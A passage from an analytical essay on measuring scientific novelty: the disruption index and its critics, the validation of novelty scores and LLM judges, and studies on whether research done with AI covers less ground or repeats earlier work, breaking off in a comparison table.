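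That was a single paper. Larger studies point the same way, though less decisively. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) examined 99,245 articles submitted to the UK's 2021 national research assessment. Articles whose abstracts contained any of 282 phrases claiming novelty got higher average quality scores from ChatGPT in all four broad subject groups. In 30 of 34 fields, the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. To check whether the articles claiming novelty were in fact more novel, Kousha and Thelwall compared ChatGPT's rankings with the scores human assessors gave each department. Those articles tended to rank higher by ChatGPT's scores than by the departmental scores. This is suggestive, but a departmental average can't show which of a department's articles were more original.

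Other tests compare models with experts. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NovBench*, collected 1,684 papers from a language-technology conference and their reviewers' comments on novelty, and found that models had a limited grasp of it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists judge AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) cites work in which AI judges preferred generated research questions that experts rated lower. Models have improved quickly, and those tested in *NovBench* included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which are now well behind the best. The weak agreement may be out of date, but better models may still be biased towards confident prose.

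### The disruption index

The disruption index starts from the idea that a paper which replaces earlier work will lead later authors to cite it *instead of* that work. Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the index in 2017 for patents. To calculate it for a paper, take the later papers that cite it, its references, or both, and sort them into three groups:

- *F* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
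- *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The full index is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

A simplified version leaves out *R*:

*D*(simple) = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B*).

Both range from −1, where every later paper that cites the work also cites its references, to 1, where none does. Suppose 10 papers cite a work, of which 6 cite only the work and 4 also cite its references. The simplified score is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Now suppose reference lists get longer, and 2 of the 6 papers add an older background paper that the work also cites. The score becomes (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2, so the work now counts as consolidating earlier research, although the ideas in the papers have not changed.

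Another problem with the full index is that *R* is often much larger than *F* and *B*. The table uses a hypothetical case in which 90 other papers cite the work's references but not the work itself, then doubles the total number of later papers in the calculation.

| Situation | *F* | *B* | *R* | Simplified index | Full index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original citations | 6 | 4 | 90 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
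| Two authors add an older reference | 4 | 6 | 90 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| Original citations, but 100 more papers cite the references | 6 | 4 | 190 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the full index halves even though everyone who cites the work treats it the same way as before. A growing literature with longer reference lists tends to push the full index towards zero.

### Has science become less disruptive?

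This weakness is central to the dispute over *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), in which Park, Leahey and Funk analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Based on citations in the five years after publication, they found that the average disruption of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010. They attributed the fall partly to scientists' reliance on narrower parts of existing knowledge.

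Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, replied that the fall comes from changes in citation networks. Reference lists have grown, which makes the network denser and pushes the index towards zero, as in the worked example. On their account, the trend is weak evidence of how innovative science is.

Holst and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*. If a database has no references on record for a paper, it can't show that later papers cite those references, so a paper with any citations at all scores exactly 1. Such gaps are more common for older papers. Suppose 20 of 100 old papers have no recorded references and the other 80 score 0.05. The average is (20 + 4)/100 = 0.24. If only 2 of 100 recent papers have no recorded references and the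 rest score 0.05, their average is about 0.07, which is about 70% lower because of better record-keeping.

Park and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. Their original analysis adjusted for the number of references and compared the real citation network with shuffled versions, and the decline remained. They also found changes in wording, such as less varied vocabulary in titles, and this evidence doesn't depend on citations. In a later reply to Holst and colleagues, they reported that a substantial decline remains when they leave out papers with no recorded references.

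The critics have shown that the headline fall of more than 90% is a poor guide to the size of any real change. It is harder for them to argue that nothing changed, because some of the evidence comes from paper titles. But even an undisputed fall in average disruption wouldn't show that scientists were making fewer disruptive discoveries. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed fairly stable, and the average would still fall if the number of ordinary papers grew.

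Their trend also ends in 2010, long before LLMs, so it can't be evidence about the effects of LLMs. With a five-year window, a paper published at the end of 2023 won't have its full score until the end of 2028. If AI tools lead authors to cite more papers in the meantime, the index may fall for that reason alone.

### Do authors recognise the novelty that the scores detect?

Developers of novelty scores, including Arts and colleagues, have often tested them on Nobel-winning papers, which should score high, and review articles, which should score low. But Nobel papers are also famous and important, so a score could pass the test by detecting something other than novelty.

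In *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*, Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead asked authors about their own papers and received answers about 2,226 papers published up to 2019. Authors said whether they had created, discovered or explained something nobody had reported before, how easily others could replace the information in the paper, and how the paper related to existing debates. Shibayama and colleagues then compared the answers with seven indicators, including disruption.

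The associations were mostly weak. When a paper's embedding distance from earlier papers was one standard deviation higher, the odds that its author called it novel were 1.33 times as high. If half of authors with average scores call their papers novel, about 57% of those with scores one standard deviation higher would do so. For new phrases, the odds were 1.13 times as high, which would mean about 53%. New single words and Uzzi and colleagues' version of the journal-pair score had no detectable association with reported novelty. A later version of the journal-pair score did, with odds 1.17 times as high.

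Indicators that use information from after publication, such as disruption, were no better overall at detecting novelty than those available at publication. On Nobel laureates' papers, however, disruption had the strongest association of the seven indicators. This pattern would make sense if disruption partly tracks a paper's prominence. Authors' reports are also an imperfect standard, because only 9.3% of the authors Shibayama and colleagues approached responded, and authors have a reason to call their own work novel. The scores' weak performance may therefore partly reflect the authors' answers.

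The indicators also detected different kinds of novelty and worked better in some disciplines than in others. They were particularly poor at identifying papers that contradicted the mainstream view. This is a serious gap when studying the capacity for discovery, because overturning an accepted answer is one of the most valuable things a researcher can do. Shibayama and colleagues advise using several indicators together and comparing only groups of papers.

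### Testing scores without human ratings

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, avoid the question of who should decide what is novel. They keep a paper fixed, change the pool of papers that a scoring system compares it with, and check whether the score moves in the right direction. Three axioms define what is right:

- *Redundancy:* the score should fall as the pool covers more of the paper's content.
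- *Relevance:* the score should rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper.
- *Temporality:* the score should fall as the pool moves later in time, because later work has had the chance to absorb the paper's ideas.

Liu and Zhai applied these axioms to ten systems, testing two of them only on redundancy, and used up to 100 papers from each of ten topics in AI research. For the hardest redundancy tests, they broke a paper into its separate claims, reworded them and inserted a share of them into different papers in the pool. The table shows, for each of five systems, the percentage of papers whose scores moved in the right direction. A system whose scores moved at random would get about 50%, and one whose scores often stayed the same would get less, because Liu and Zhai count a tie as a failure.

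| How the system scores a paper | Exact copy added | Reworded copy added | A quarter of its claims planted | Pool from a distant field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance to the nearest paper | 100% | 99% | 66% | 100% |
| How crowded its neighbourhood of embeddings is | 99% | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| Claim-by-claim comparison (NovaScore) | 73% | 49% | 43% | 46% |
| AI judge that searches the literature (AI Scientist) | 70% | 73% | 50% | 89% |
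| AI rating of the abstract with related papers (RAG-Novelty) | 28% | 26% | 24% | 29% |

The two embedding measures almost always caught a copied paper, even a reworded one. They did much worse when the same ideas were spread across several papers, since no single paper in the pool then lay very close to the original. A field could therefore produce many papers that recombine known claims, and an embedding score might still rate them as fairly novel. (Recombining known claims can be a contribution in itself, so a low score wouldn't always be right either.)

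OpenNovelty, a system that writes an assessment with cited evidence, did better. In two topics, it traced every exact copy to its source, as well as 76–78% of the papers whose claims Liu and Zhai had scattered through the pool. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. So an automatic system can detect repeated ideas, although Liu and Zhai tested OpenNovelty on only 50 papers per topic because of the cost.

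Real disputes gave a similar result to the planted claims. Liu and Zhai found 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had challenged a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work to the pool lowered the nearest-distance score in only 25% of cases, because in the rest some other paper was already closer. The named work was typically about the eighth closest, so a measure that averaged over the nearest 20 or so papers would have changed in more than half of these cases.

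Liu and Zhai tested whether a system's novelty scores fall once an idea has spread. They compared each paper's score against the most recent work before it with its score against work published after it. They used the later work only for this test, not to judge how novel the paper was when it appeared. No system reliably gave the lower score against the later work. Even when the later papers included some that cited the original, the systems did no better than chance. The embedding measures seem to respond to how a period's papers are worded as well as to what they contain, which is a reason for caution in comparing average scores from 2016 and 2026.

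The benchmark covers only AI research, and each pool holds one or two thousand papers, far fewer than a real literature. Liu and Zhai ran some of the language-model systems on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, because newer models usually don't provide the probabilities the systems needed. A better model might improve those systems' results. Liu and Zhai acknowledge that passing every test wouldn't prove that a score measures novelty. But a score that hardly changes when someone adds an exact copy of the paper to the pool is clearly not measuring it.

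### Reviewers' ratings of novelty also reflect quality

Liu and Zhai distrusted human ratings of novelty because reviewers' ratings at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, closely tracked whether papers were accepted. ICLR asked its reviewers in 2022 and 2023 to rate technical and empirical novelty. Among papers on which reviewers agreed, Liu and Zhai took the 100 rated highest and the 100 rated lowest for each kind of novelty. Whether a paper was in the high or low group correctly predicted the conference's decision 93.5% of the time for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty.

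Most scoring systems had little or no correlation with the reviewers' ratings. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) The exception was RAG-Novelty, which Lin, Peng and Fang (2025) introduced in *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*. Its scores correlated at 0.69 with reviewers' ratings of technical novelty. But when Liu and Zhai replaced the summary of related work with one from a random other paper, the correlation was still 0.68. The scores evidently depended on the title and abstract and hardly at all on earlier work, so the model had probably learned to recognise good papers.

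The correlation vanished among accepted papers alone. That is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all the accepted papers in the sample came from the high-novelty group, so their ratings differed little. Liu and Zhai also chose extreme cases, and novelty may be easier to separate from quality among ordinary papers. Still, the swapped summaries are strong evidence that a score can agree well with experts on novelty without comparing a paper with earlier research.

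Lin and colleagues avoid human ratings in their own test by assuming that the later of two papers is more novel. The test therefore can't help determine whether science is becoming more or less novel, because it assumes an answer to that question.

### The Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge

The largest attempt to check novelty scores against expert opinion is the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, which a group of British research bodies and their partners launched in September 2025. The organisers set it up because, they said, nobody had validated the existing measures at scale and across fields. Its *Challenge Statement* offered £300,000 to the team whose scores best replicated the experts' ratings.

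Anajama (2026) reports in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project* that more than 41,000 experts assessed 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines, and 30 teams tried to predict their ratings. The organisers chose not to define novelty in advance, so new theories, methods, datasets and combinations of ideas could all count. Demes (2026) adds in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* that the experts had the full text of each paper. Demes also reports that the teams never saw the ratings and the evaluators didn't know which team had submitted which scores.

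A team from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany won in June 2026 with a system called LLM-Evaluated Novelty and Significance (LENS). In LENS, a language model reads a paper and some of the works it cites, and reconstructs what researchers knew and which questions were open at the time. The model then assesses whether the paper adds a new method, a surprising result or a solution to an unsolved problem, and weighs arguments for and against its novelty. It outputs a score from 0 to 100, an interval indicating the model's confidence, and a written justification that a reader can check.

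How well LENS did in absolute terms is less clear. The Jülich team's announcement, *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026), reports that it had the best results on every criterion, while Demes reports the best results on most. Both, like Anajama, give its rank among the entries but no figure for how closely it matched the experts or how closely the experts agreed with one another. There was barely more than one expert per paper, so unless many experts rated several papers, probably few papers had the two ratings needed to measure agreement.

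Agreement among the experts limits how well any system can predict their ratings. Suppose two experts' ratings of the same papers typically have a correlation of 0.3. Under the usual assumption that each rating is the shared view plus independent error, even a system that knew the shared view perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.55 (the square root of 0.3) with a single expert's ratings. A system with a correlation of 0.4 would then predict one expert's ratings better than another expert could, but would still leave 84% of the variation unexplained.

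Sarah Otner, who led the project, told Anajama that the aim was to model people who disagree, not to reach perfection. Ben Steyn of the UK Metascience Unit, another organiser, said that there was some significant consensus and that a computer could detect it "more reliably than a given human can detect it". If he is right, LENS may be a useful substitute for asking one more expert. But first place among 30 entries is not enough to support Anajama's conclusion that AI can be "trusted" to detect patterns of novelty.

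The Challenge experts' ratings may also partly reflect how good they thought the papers were. The ICLR results show that reviewers' novelty ratings can be hard to separate from overall quality. The Challenge's experts may have kept the two apart more easily because they weren't deciding which papers to accept. But they rated innovativeness as well as novelty, and the Jülich team defines novelty as a contribution to scientific progress, not mere dissimilarity. LENS may therefore have won partly by predicting which papers experts would think were good. That might suit a funder, but someone testing whether AI leads researchers to stay closer to existing knowledge needs a measure of distance alone, and would do better to use LENS alongside an embedding score.

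OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, is considering whether to publish a LENS-style score for its whole collection. Demes lists several unresolved problems, including the cost of running a language model on hundreds of millions of works and the risk that authors will tailor their writing to score well. The validation so far covers only journal articles, but much of the rise in output since LLMs arrived is in preprints. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* describes further work on how funders could use such indicators fairly and what perverse incentives they might create.

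### What a novelty score can say about papers and people

A novelty score is most useful for comparing large groups of similar papers. If several kinds of score show that one group cites more unusual pairs of journals, uses more new phrases and differs more from earlier work, that is decent evidence that its papers are more novel on average. Random errors in individual scores matter less in such comparisons because they mostly cancel out. If the random error in each paper's score has a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average for 10,000 papers will typically be off by only about 0.2 points.

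Bias doesn't shrink in this way. If AI editing makes abstracts sound more original and this adds 3 points to every score, the average will be 3 points too high whether there are 100 papers or 10 million. Bias is a particular danger when language models do the scoring, because AI may also have helped write the papers. The models' scores for old papers might also reflect hindsight, since their training data can include what became of the ideas. Liu and Zhai could control which papers a model retrieved but couldn't remove what it had learned in training. And if a company replaces the model behind a score, a change in scores from one year to the next may come from the new model.

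Fixing all these problems would still not make the score a measure of people's ability. Suppose a researcher adopts AI and the average score of their papers rises from 50 to 60. The researcher may have become more imaginative, or the AI may have supplied the better ideas. The researcher may also have moved to a newer topic, or used the time saved on routine work to attempt a riskier project that they were already capable of. Because the later papers were written with AI, their scores at best reflect how well the researcher performs with assistance.

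A fall from 60 to 50 would be just as ambiguous. Scientists in Gans's model can choose less novel projects without losing ability, and a new funding rule might also make a researcher less adventurous.

Novelty scores also measure only part of the capacity for discovery. They give some indication of whether people pose new questions and offer new answers, but almost none of whether people can tell which answers are right. Arleo's fabricated paper was novel in a sense, since nobody had used its invented units before. A researcher who sees that an exciting result is an artefact and drops it shows good judgement but produces no paper to score.

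## Whether research done with AI covers less ground or repeats more

Several teams have used novelty scores or similar measures to compare research that involves AI with research that doesn't, or papers from before and after ChatGPT. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the difference comes from what each team counted. One team found that papers using AI cover less ground than others, and another found them more creative. A third found that papers repeat earlier work more than they used to, while a fourth found that little has changed since 2022.

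### AI-method papers cover slightly less ground

The best-known result comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They searched 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology for those that use AI as a research method. They left out computer science and mathematics, where most papers that develop AI itself appear.

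To find the AI-method papers, they trained a small language model on titles and abstracts in two rounds. The first round used examples from eight well-known AI journals and conferences. They then used the model to find other journals and conferences that mostly publish AI work, which supplied better examples for the second round. Twelve experts labelled a sample of 1,320 papers, with three experts labelling each one. Against these labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that use AI with the share of AI papers that the model finds. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

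Hao and colleagues then compared the two groups by knowledge extent, which is the largest distance between the centre of a batch of papers and any paper's embedding. A bigger batch is more likely to include a remote paper, so they kept the batches the same size. In each discipline they drew 1,000 AI-method papers and 1,000 others at random, calculated both extents, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI-method papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

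They also looked at why AI is used more on some topics than others. AI use was related to how much data was available, but had almost no relation to how topical an area was, how much impact it already had or how highly funders ranked it. This fits the worry of Bisht and colleagues that researchers who start from machine learning will look for problems with plenty of data. It fits less well with the idea that AI users just follow fashion.

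### Why this doesn't show that science has narrowed

Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" by 4.63%. But that figure is the difference between papers that use AI methods and papers that don't. A random batch of 1,000 papers from their whole collection would contain only seven or eight AI-method papers. The most distant paper in the batch would nearly always be one of the others, so AI users' choices would barely change the extent of science as a whole.

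A group that studies a narrow range of topics can still add to what science covers. Suppose researchers study 100 topics, and then some of them adopt AI and work on 20 topics, 5 of which are new. If other people keep studying all of the original 100, science now covers 105. If the adopters drop 10 of the original topics that nobody else studies, science covers 95. The AI group covers 20 topics in both cases, so to tell the cases apart, we would need to know what the adopters would have studied without AI.

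The way the AI group was chosen is also a problem. The classifier selects papers whose titles and abstracts read like AI research, and the embeddings come from those same titles and abstracts. Any group of papers that share a method will tend to look compact in these embeddings. Chemistry papers that use mass spectrometry would probably cover less ground than a random sample of chemistry papers, but that wouldn't show that mass spectrometry narrows chemists' thinking. A fairer test would compare AI-method papers with papers that share another popular method.

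Because the extent depends on a single paper, a few stray papers, such as records filed under the wrong discipline, can also produce a gap. Suppose 1 in 500 ordinary papers is a stray, but the classifier screens out most strays, so that only 1 in 5,000 AI-method papers is one. About 86% of the ordinary batches would then contain at least one stray, against 18% of the AI batches. The typical ordinary batch would have a larger extent even if the remaining papers in both groups were spread identically. Hao and colleagues partly address this by also calculating the entropy of each batch, which is higher when papers are spread more evenly over the map and doesn't depend on the most distant one. Entropy was lower for AI-method papers in every discipline, so they probably do cluster more than others, although this result doesn't resolve the problem of shared vocabulary.

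Most of the evidence is also old. Hao and colleagues divide their period into machine learning (1980–2014), deep learning (2015–2022) and generative AI (from 2023). Support vector machines and principal component analysis, both from the machine learning era, are among the most common methods in the AI group. The results for the generative era are in the same direction, but Hao and colleagues call that analysis preliminary. They also acknowledge that they miss AI use that papers don't mention and that they can't fully establish cause.

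### Follow-up papers that ignore one another

Hao and colleagues also examined what happens after an AI-method paper appears. If *n* later papers cite it, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among them. If *k* of those pairs are linked by a citation, then

follow-on engagement = 2*k* / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Hao and colleagues found that follow-ups to AI-method papers are linked to each other 22% less often than follow-ups to other papers. Ten follow-up papers make 45 pairs, so if 9 pairs (20%) were linked for a paper that didn't use AI, about 7 (16%) would be linked for one that did. They interpret this as a star-shaped pattern, in which many papers cite one popular work but don't build on each other. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* calls the result "lonely crowds" and describes scientists converging on the same solutions to known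 problems.

That goes further than the evidence, because none of the measures assesses solutions. A less worrying explanation is that papers citing the same AI method may come from unrelated fields. Hao and colleagues found that papers citing an AI-method paper cover 3.46% *more* ground than those citing other papers. A cell biologist and a geologist, for example, may both cite the same image-recognition method but have no particular reason to cite each other.

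Citation counts may also explain some of the gap. Suppose each set of follow-up papers contains twice as many linked pairs as papers. Ten papers would have 20 linked pairs out of 45 possible pairs, or 44%, while 20 papers would have 40 out of 190, or 21%. Engagement would halve even though the average paper had as many links as before. AI-method papers receive about twice as many citations a year as others, so comparing papers with equal numbers of citations would be more informative.

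As further evidence of duplicated work, Hao and colleagues compared 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work. The closest pairs that didn't cite each other were 76.51% closer together than the closest pairs that did. But about 539 million pairs had no citation between them and only 52 million had one, and the smallest distance in a group ten times larger will usually be smaller. A few of the closest pairs could also be two records of the same paper. At the median, which is less sensitive to these problems, pairs that didn't cite each other were 18.11% farther apart than pairs that did.

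Citations are also spread less evenly among AI-method papers than among others. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper gets them all, was 0.754 for AI-method papers and 0.690 for others. Multiplying the average citation count by twice the coefficient gives the average gap between two randomly chosen papers. If both groups averaged 10 citations per paper, that gap would be about 15 citations for AI-method papers and 14 for others, a real but modest difference. It may reflect how readers behave more than what AI users choose to study.

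### AI-method papers score higher on creativity

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result, based on 1.13 million papers published between 2004 and 2024. About 698,000 of these use AI as a research method, and the rest come from a random sample of other papers.

They used two separate novelty scores, a version of the journal-pair score and whether a paper introduced a new phrase that at least one later paper reused. To measure creativity, they averaged each paper's percentile ranks for novelty and citations and checked whether the result was in the top tenth. Their abstract reports that AI-method papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth. The full results range from 4.9 to 11.6 points, depending on which novelty score they used and whether they counted citations over three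 years or ten.

Ding and colleagues also separated three kinds of AI paper. *Tool* papers apply an existing AI model to a problem in some field, *adaptation* papers modify a model to suit the problem, and *foundational* papers develop AI methods. For each kind, the table shows how much more likely a paper was to reach a given standard than a paper without AI, in percentage points, after adjusting for field, year, number of authors and similar factors. The creativity columns use three years of citations.

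| Use of AI | Top tenth for unusual journal pairs | New phrase that others reuse | Top tenth for creativity, using journal pairs | Top tenth for creativity, using new phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 19.1 | 2.3 | 12.6 | 3.3 |
| Adaptation | 12.0 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Foundational | 10.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The largest number in the table is the least impressive because a biologist who runs a standard vision model on cell images will cite both AI and biology journals, and that pairing counts as unusual however routine the work is. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the effect for tool papers may be partly, "perhaps even largely", mechanical. The results for adaptation are harder to dismiss, because borrowing a method doesn't automatically give a field new terms that others take up. Some of those terms, though, could name new model designs rather than new facts about cells or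 rocks.

The new-phrase result also depends on the adjustments. Before adjustment, AI-method papers were slightly *less* likely than others to introduce a phrase that was later reused (20.6% against 22.4%), because tool papers rarely did.

Citations make up half of the creativity score, which favors popular subjects. A paper in the 80th percentile for novelty and the 98th for citations gets the same score as one with the two figures swapped. AI-method papers are heavily cited, perhaps partly because the methods are fashionable. The three-year results also exclude papers published from 2022 on, so they don't measure ChatGPT's effects. Ding and colleagues didn't observe who used language models for writing or ideas.

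The findings of Ding and colleagues and those of Hao and colleagues can both be true, because Ding and colleagues scored papers one at a time, whereas Hao and colleagues measured how far a group of papers spreads out. If 50 biologists each applied the same vision model to a different kind of cell, each paper would combine AI and biology references and so score well on journal pairs. But the 50 papers would resemble one another, so as a group they would cover little ground.

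### More text that resembles recent work

Few papers use AI methods, but language models can affect how almost anyone writes. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, therefore examined whether papers in general, regardless of AI use, had come to resemble earlier ones. They searched CORE, a large collection of open-access research, for papers on eight subjects ranging from astrophysics to psychology. For each subject and each year from 2015 to 2025, they compared 300 papers with 3,000 from the preceding five years. They kept the comparison pool at 3,000 because a growing pool would offer more chances of a match.

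Doron-Arad and Mossel cut each paper into overlapping passages of 160 words and embedded them. Two passages matched if they shared at least six substantial words and their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.84, where 1 means identical. The researchers threw out any match between papers with an author in common, and any match containing the same five words in a row, which removes most copying and standard wording.

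From 2015 to 2020, an average of 0.432% of a paper's text matched earlier work. By 2025 the average had roughly tripled to 1.343%. In a paper of 8,000 words, that is a rise from about 35 matching words to 107. About a quarter of papers in 2025 had any match, and in those papers the matching text made up roughly 5% of the whole. The average rose mainly because more papers had a match, not because the matches were longer. Authors cited the matching paper in only about 5% of cases. The missing citations needn't mean misconduct, since two authors can write similar paragraphs without having read each other.

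Passages can be similar without expressing the same idea, so Doron-Arad and Mossel had one language model summarise each matched passage in a short sentence and another judge whether the two summaries made essentially the same scientific point. Only 614 of 9,943 pairs did, but the number of such pairs rose from about 26 a year in 2015–2020 to 139 in 2025. Some of them could be background statements that many papers in a field make, so these matches don't show that the papers' main findings were the same.

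In Europe PMC, a separate database of biomedical and related papers, the matching share rose from 1.556% to 2.972% across three subjects. The starting share was more than three times that in CORE, so the level clearly depends on the database and the subjects. The upward trend is more dependable than the levels, and it held after checks on paper length, publishers and topics. However, the samples consist of the papers that search engines ranked highest, which may not be typical of science.

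Doron-Arad and Mossel found that a rise starting in 2021 fitted best. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, too late to have started such a rise. A flat line up to 2020 followed by a straight climb correlates with the yearly averages at 0.99, so any sudden jump when ChatGPT arrived would have to be small. The exact starting year is less certain than the rise, because they tested the significance of the flat-then-rising pattern but not whether the rise began in 2021 rather than 2022.

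They think it's plausible that language models sped up an existing trend, but they don't claim to have found the cause. The pandemic is another possible cause, since it gave many fields a shared subject at about the right time. It can hardly be the whole explanation, because the matching share was higher in 2025 than in 2015–2020 in all eight subjects, including astrophysics and quantum computing.

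### Few breaks in the trend after 2022

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The computer science, mathematics and physics papers came from arXiv, and the health and life sciences papers came from PubMed Central, a free biomedical archive. They looked for trends in vocabulary, paper structure, collaboration and topic diversity that changed direction after 2022, and found few.

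They defined topic diversity as the average distance between two randomly chosen papers from the same discipline and year. The distance depends on how often each paper uses each term. It is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. If one paper uses terms A and B equally often and another uses B and C equally often, half of their text overlaps and the distance is about 0.71. (This is the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of a measure of how far each paper's term frequencies lie from the average of the two.)

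The table gives the yearly change in topic diversity, in thousandths. Bekkerman and colleagues calculated it once from all the words in each paper and once from technical terms alone.

| Discipline | All words, to 2022 | All words, after 2022 | Technical terms, to 2022 | Technical terms, after 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −3.3 | −2.5 | −1.9 | −1.1 |
| Mathematics | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
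| Physics | −1.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Health sciences | −1.2 | −5.0 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Life sciences | −1.3 | −5.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Computer science has been narrowing throughout, though a little more slowly since 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the field's concentration on deep learning. In the health and life sciences, measured diversity fell more than four times as fast after 2022, which would fit the fears of AI's critics, but most of the decline disappears in the technical-term columns, which exclude 105 stock phrases. Bekkerman and colleagues found that many of the terms biomedical papers shared came from licences, data-sharing statements and lists of author contributions, which journals had been standardising.

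This is a useful warning for anyone who measures similarity from full texts, but it is unlikely to explain Doron-Arad and Mossel's result. They discarded the first 15% and last 22% of each paper, where such statements usually appear, and a language model that checked their matches rejected only 344 of 10,287 as lacking scientific content.

Bekkerman and colleagues' title claims more than their data can show. They have 11 yearly averages per discipline, only three of them after 2022. Even with the standard phrases removed, diversity in health sciences fell between three and four times as fast after 2022 as before. The change wasn't statistically significant by their strict standard, but the margin of error runs from a slight improvement to a decline several times steeper than the old one. They suspect leftover standard phrases explain what remains, and they may be right, but a real narrowing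 of that size would look much the same. They also ran equivalence and Bayesian tests, which are better suited to showing that nothing changed, but three years of data are too few for any test to show much.

Topic diversity, when defined as the average distance between random pairs of papers, also barely falls when papers repeat each other. Suppose 10,000 papers have nothing in common, so that the average distance across their roughly 50 million pairs is 1. If half of the papers were replaced with reworded versions of the other half, written by different authors, the number of distinct contributions would halve. But only 5,000 of the 50 million pairs would consist of a paper and its reworded version, so even if the distance within those pairs were 0, the average would fall only from 1 to 0.9999. Doron-Arad and Mossel searched for the closest matches instead of computing an average, so their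 method is better suited to finding this kind of repetition, provided that the earlier paper is in the comparison pool.

### Grant proposals and story ideas

Trends over time can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating AI's effect by comparing proposals by the same investigator. Two large American universities gave them about 5,700 confidential proposals written for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), including rejected ones. The researchers also used about 131,000 public descriptions of funded projects.

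They estimated how much of each abstract a language model had altered by comparing its word frequencies with those of human-written abstracts from 2021 and of model-rewritten versions of those same abstracts. They then ranked the abstracts within each year by their average embedding distance from everything the agency had funded the year before. When an investigator's text was at the 75th percentile for signs of AI rather than the 25th, the funded project ranked about 5 percentile points lower for distinctiveness at the NSF and about 4 lower at the NIH. The proposals showed the same pattern.

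Polishing with AI might make texts sound alike without changing their ideas. Qian and colleagues tested this by having a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, and comparing their distinctiveness before and after. The average hardly changed, which is good evidence that rewording alone isn't responsible for any increase in similarity. The test doesn't rule out that AI affects how people frame a project when they draft with it from scratch, which is a bigger intervention than rewriting a finished abstract.

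The more serious doubt is that investigators may use AI more for some kinds of proposals than for others. An investigator may write a bold proposal with care and let a model draft a safe one. Comparing each investigator's own proposals doesn't remove this problem, so Qian and colleagues present their results as associations.

NIH proposals with heavier signs of AI use were also about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding. Those that were funded led to about 5% more papers, with no detectable increase in highly cited ones. NSF proposals showed neither pattern. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian suggests that reviewers may favour incremental projects that promise several papers, and that AI helps proposals fit that template, but calls this speculation. If this is right, the NIH's funding choices would add to the narrowing, and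 investigators would have a good reason to write less distinctive proposals even when they could think of more distinctive ones.

Experiments give firmer evidence of cause. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (Safari and Babaei, 2026) cites one by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which access to AI-generated ideas led people to write short stories that raters judged more creative but that were also more alike. A good suggestion helps each writer, but the stories become less varied because the suggestions are similar. The same could easily happen with research questions. But the size of the effect may differ in science because, unlike a story, a research idea can be contradicted by data, and a scientist's laboratory, budget and colleagues usually limit which suggestions are worth taking.

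Safari and Babaei found a pattern that shared AI tools could explain, though they didn't observe who used AI. They studied 13,847 articles in information-systems journals. Before 2023, articles whose first authors worked in countries where English isn't dominant were about 0.20 standard deviations farther from recent work than the other articles. After 2022, that gap shrank by about 0.18 standard deviations. Because they standardised the scores within each year, the results show how the two groups changed relative to each other, but not whether the journals as a whole became less novel.

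### Why the results differ

| Work | How it identifies AI use | Years | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | AI methods evident from the title or abstract | 1980–2025 | How far a group of papers spreads out |
| Ding and colleagues | The same, sorted by type of use | 2004–2024 | Novelty and citations of single papers |
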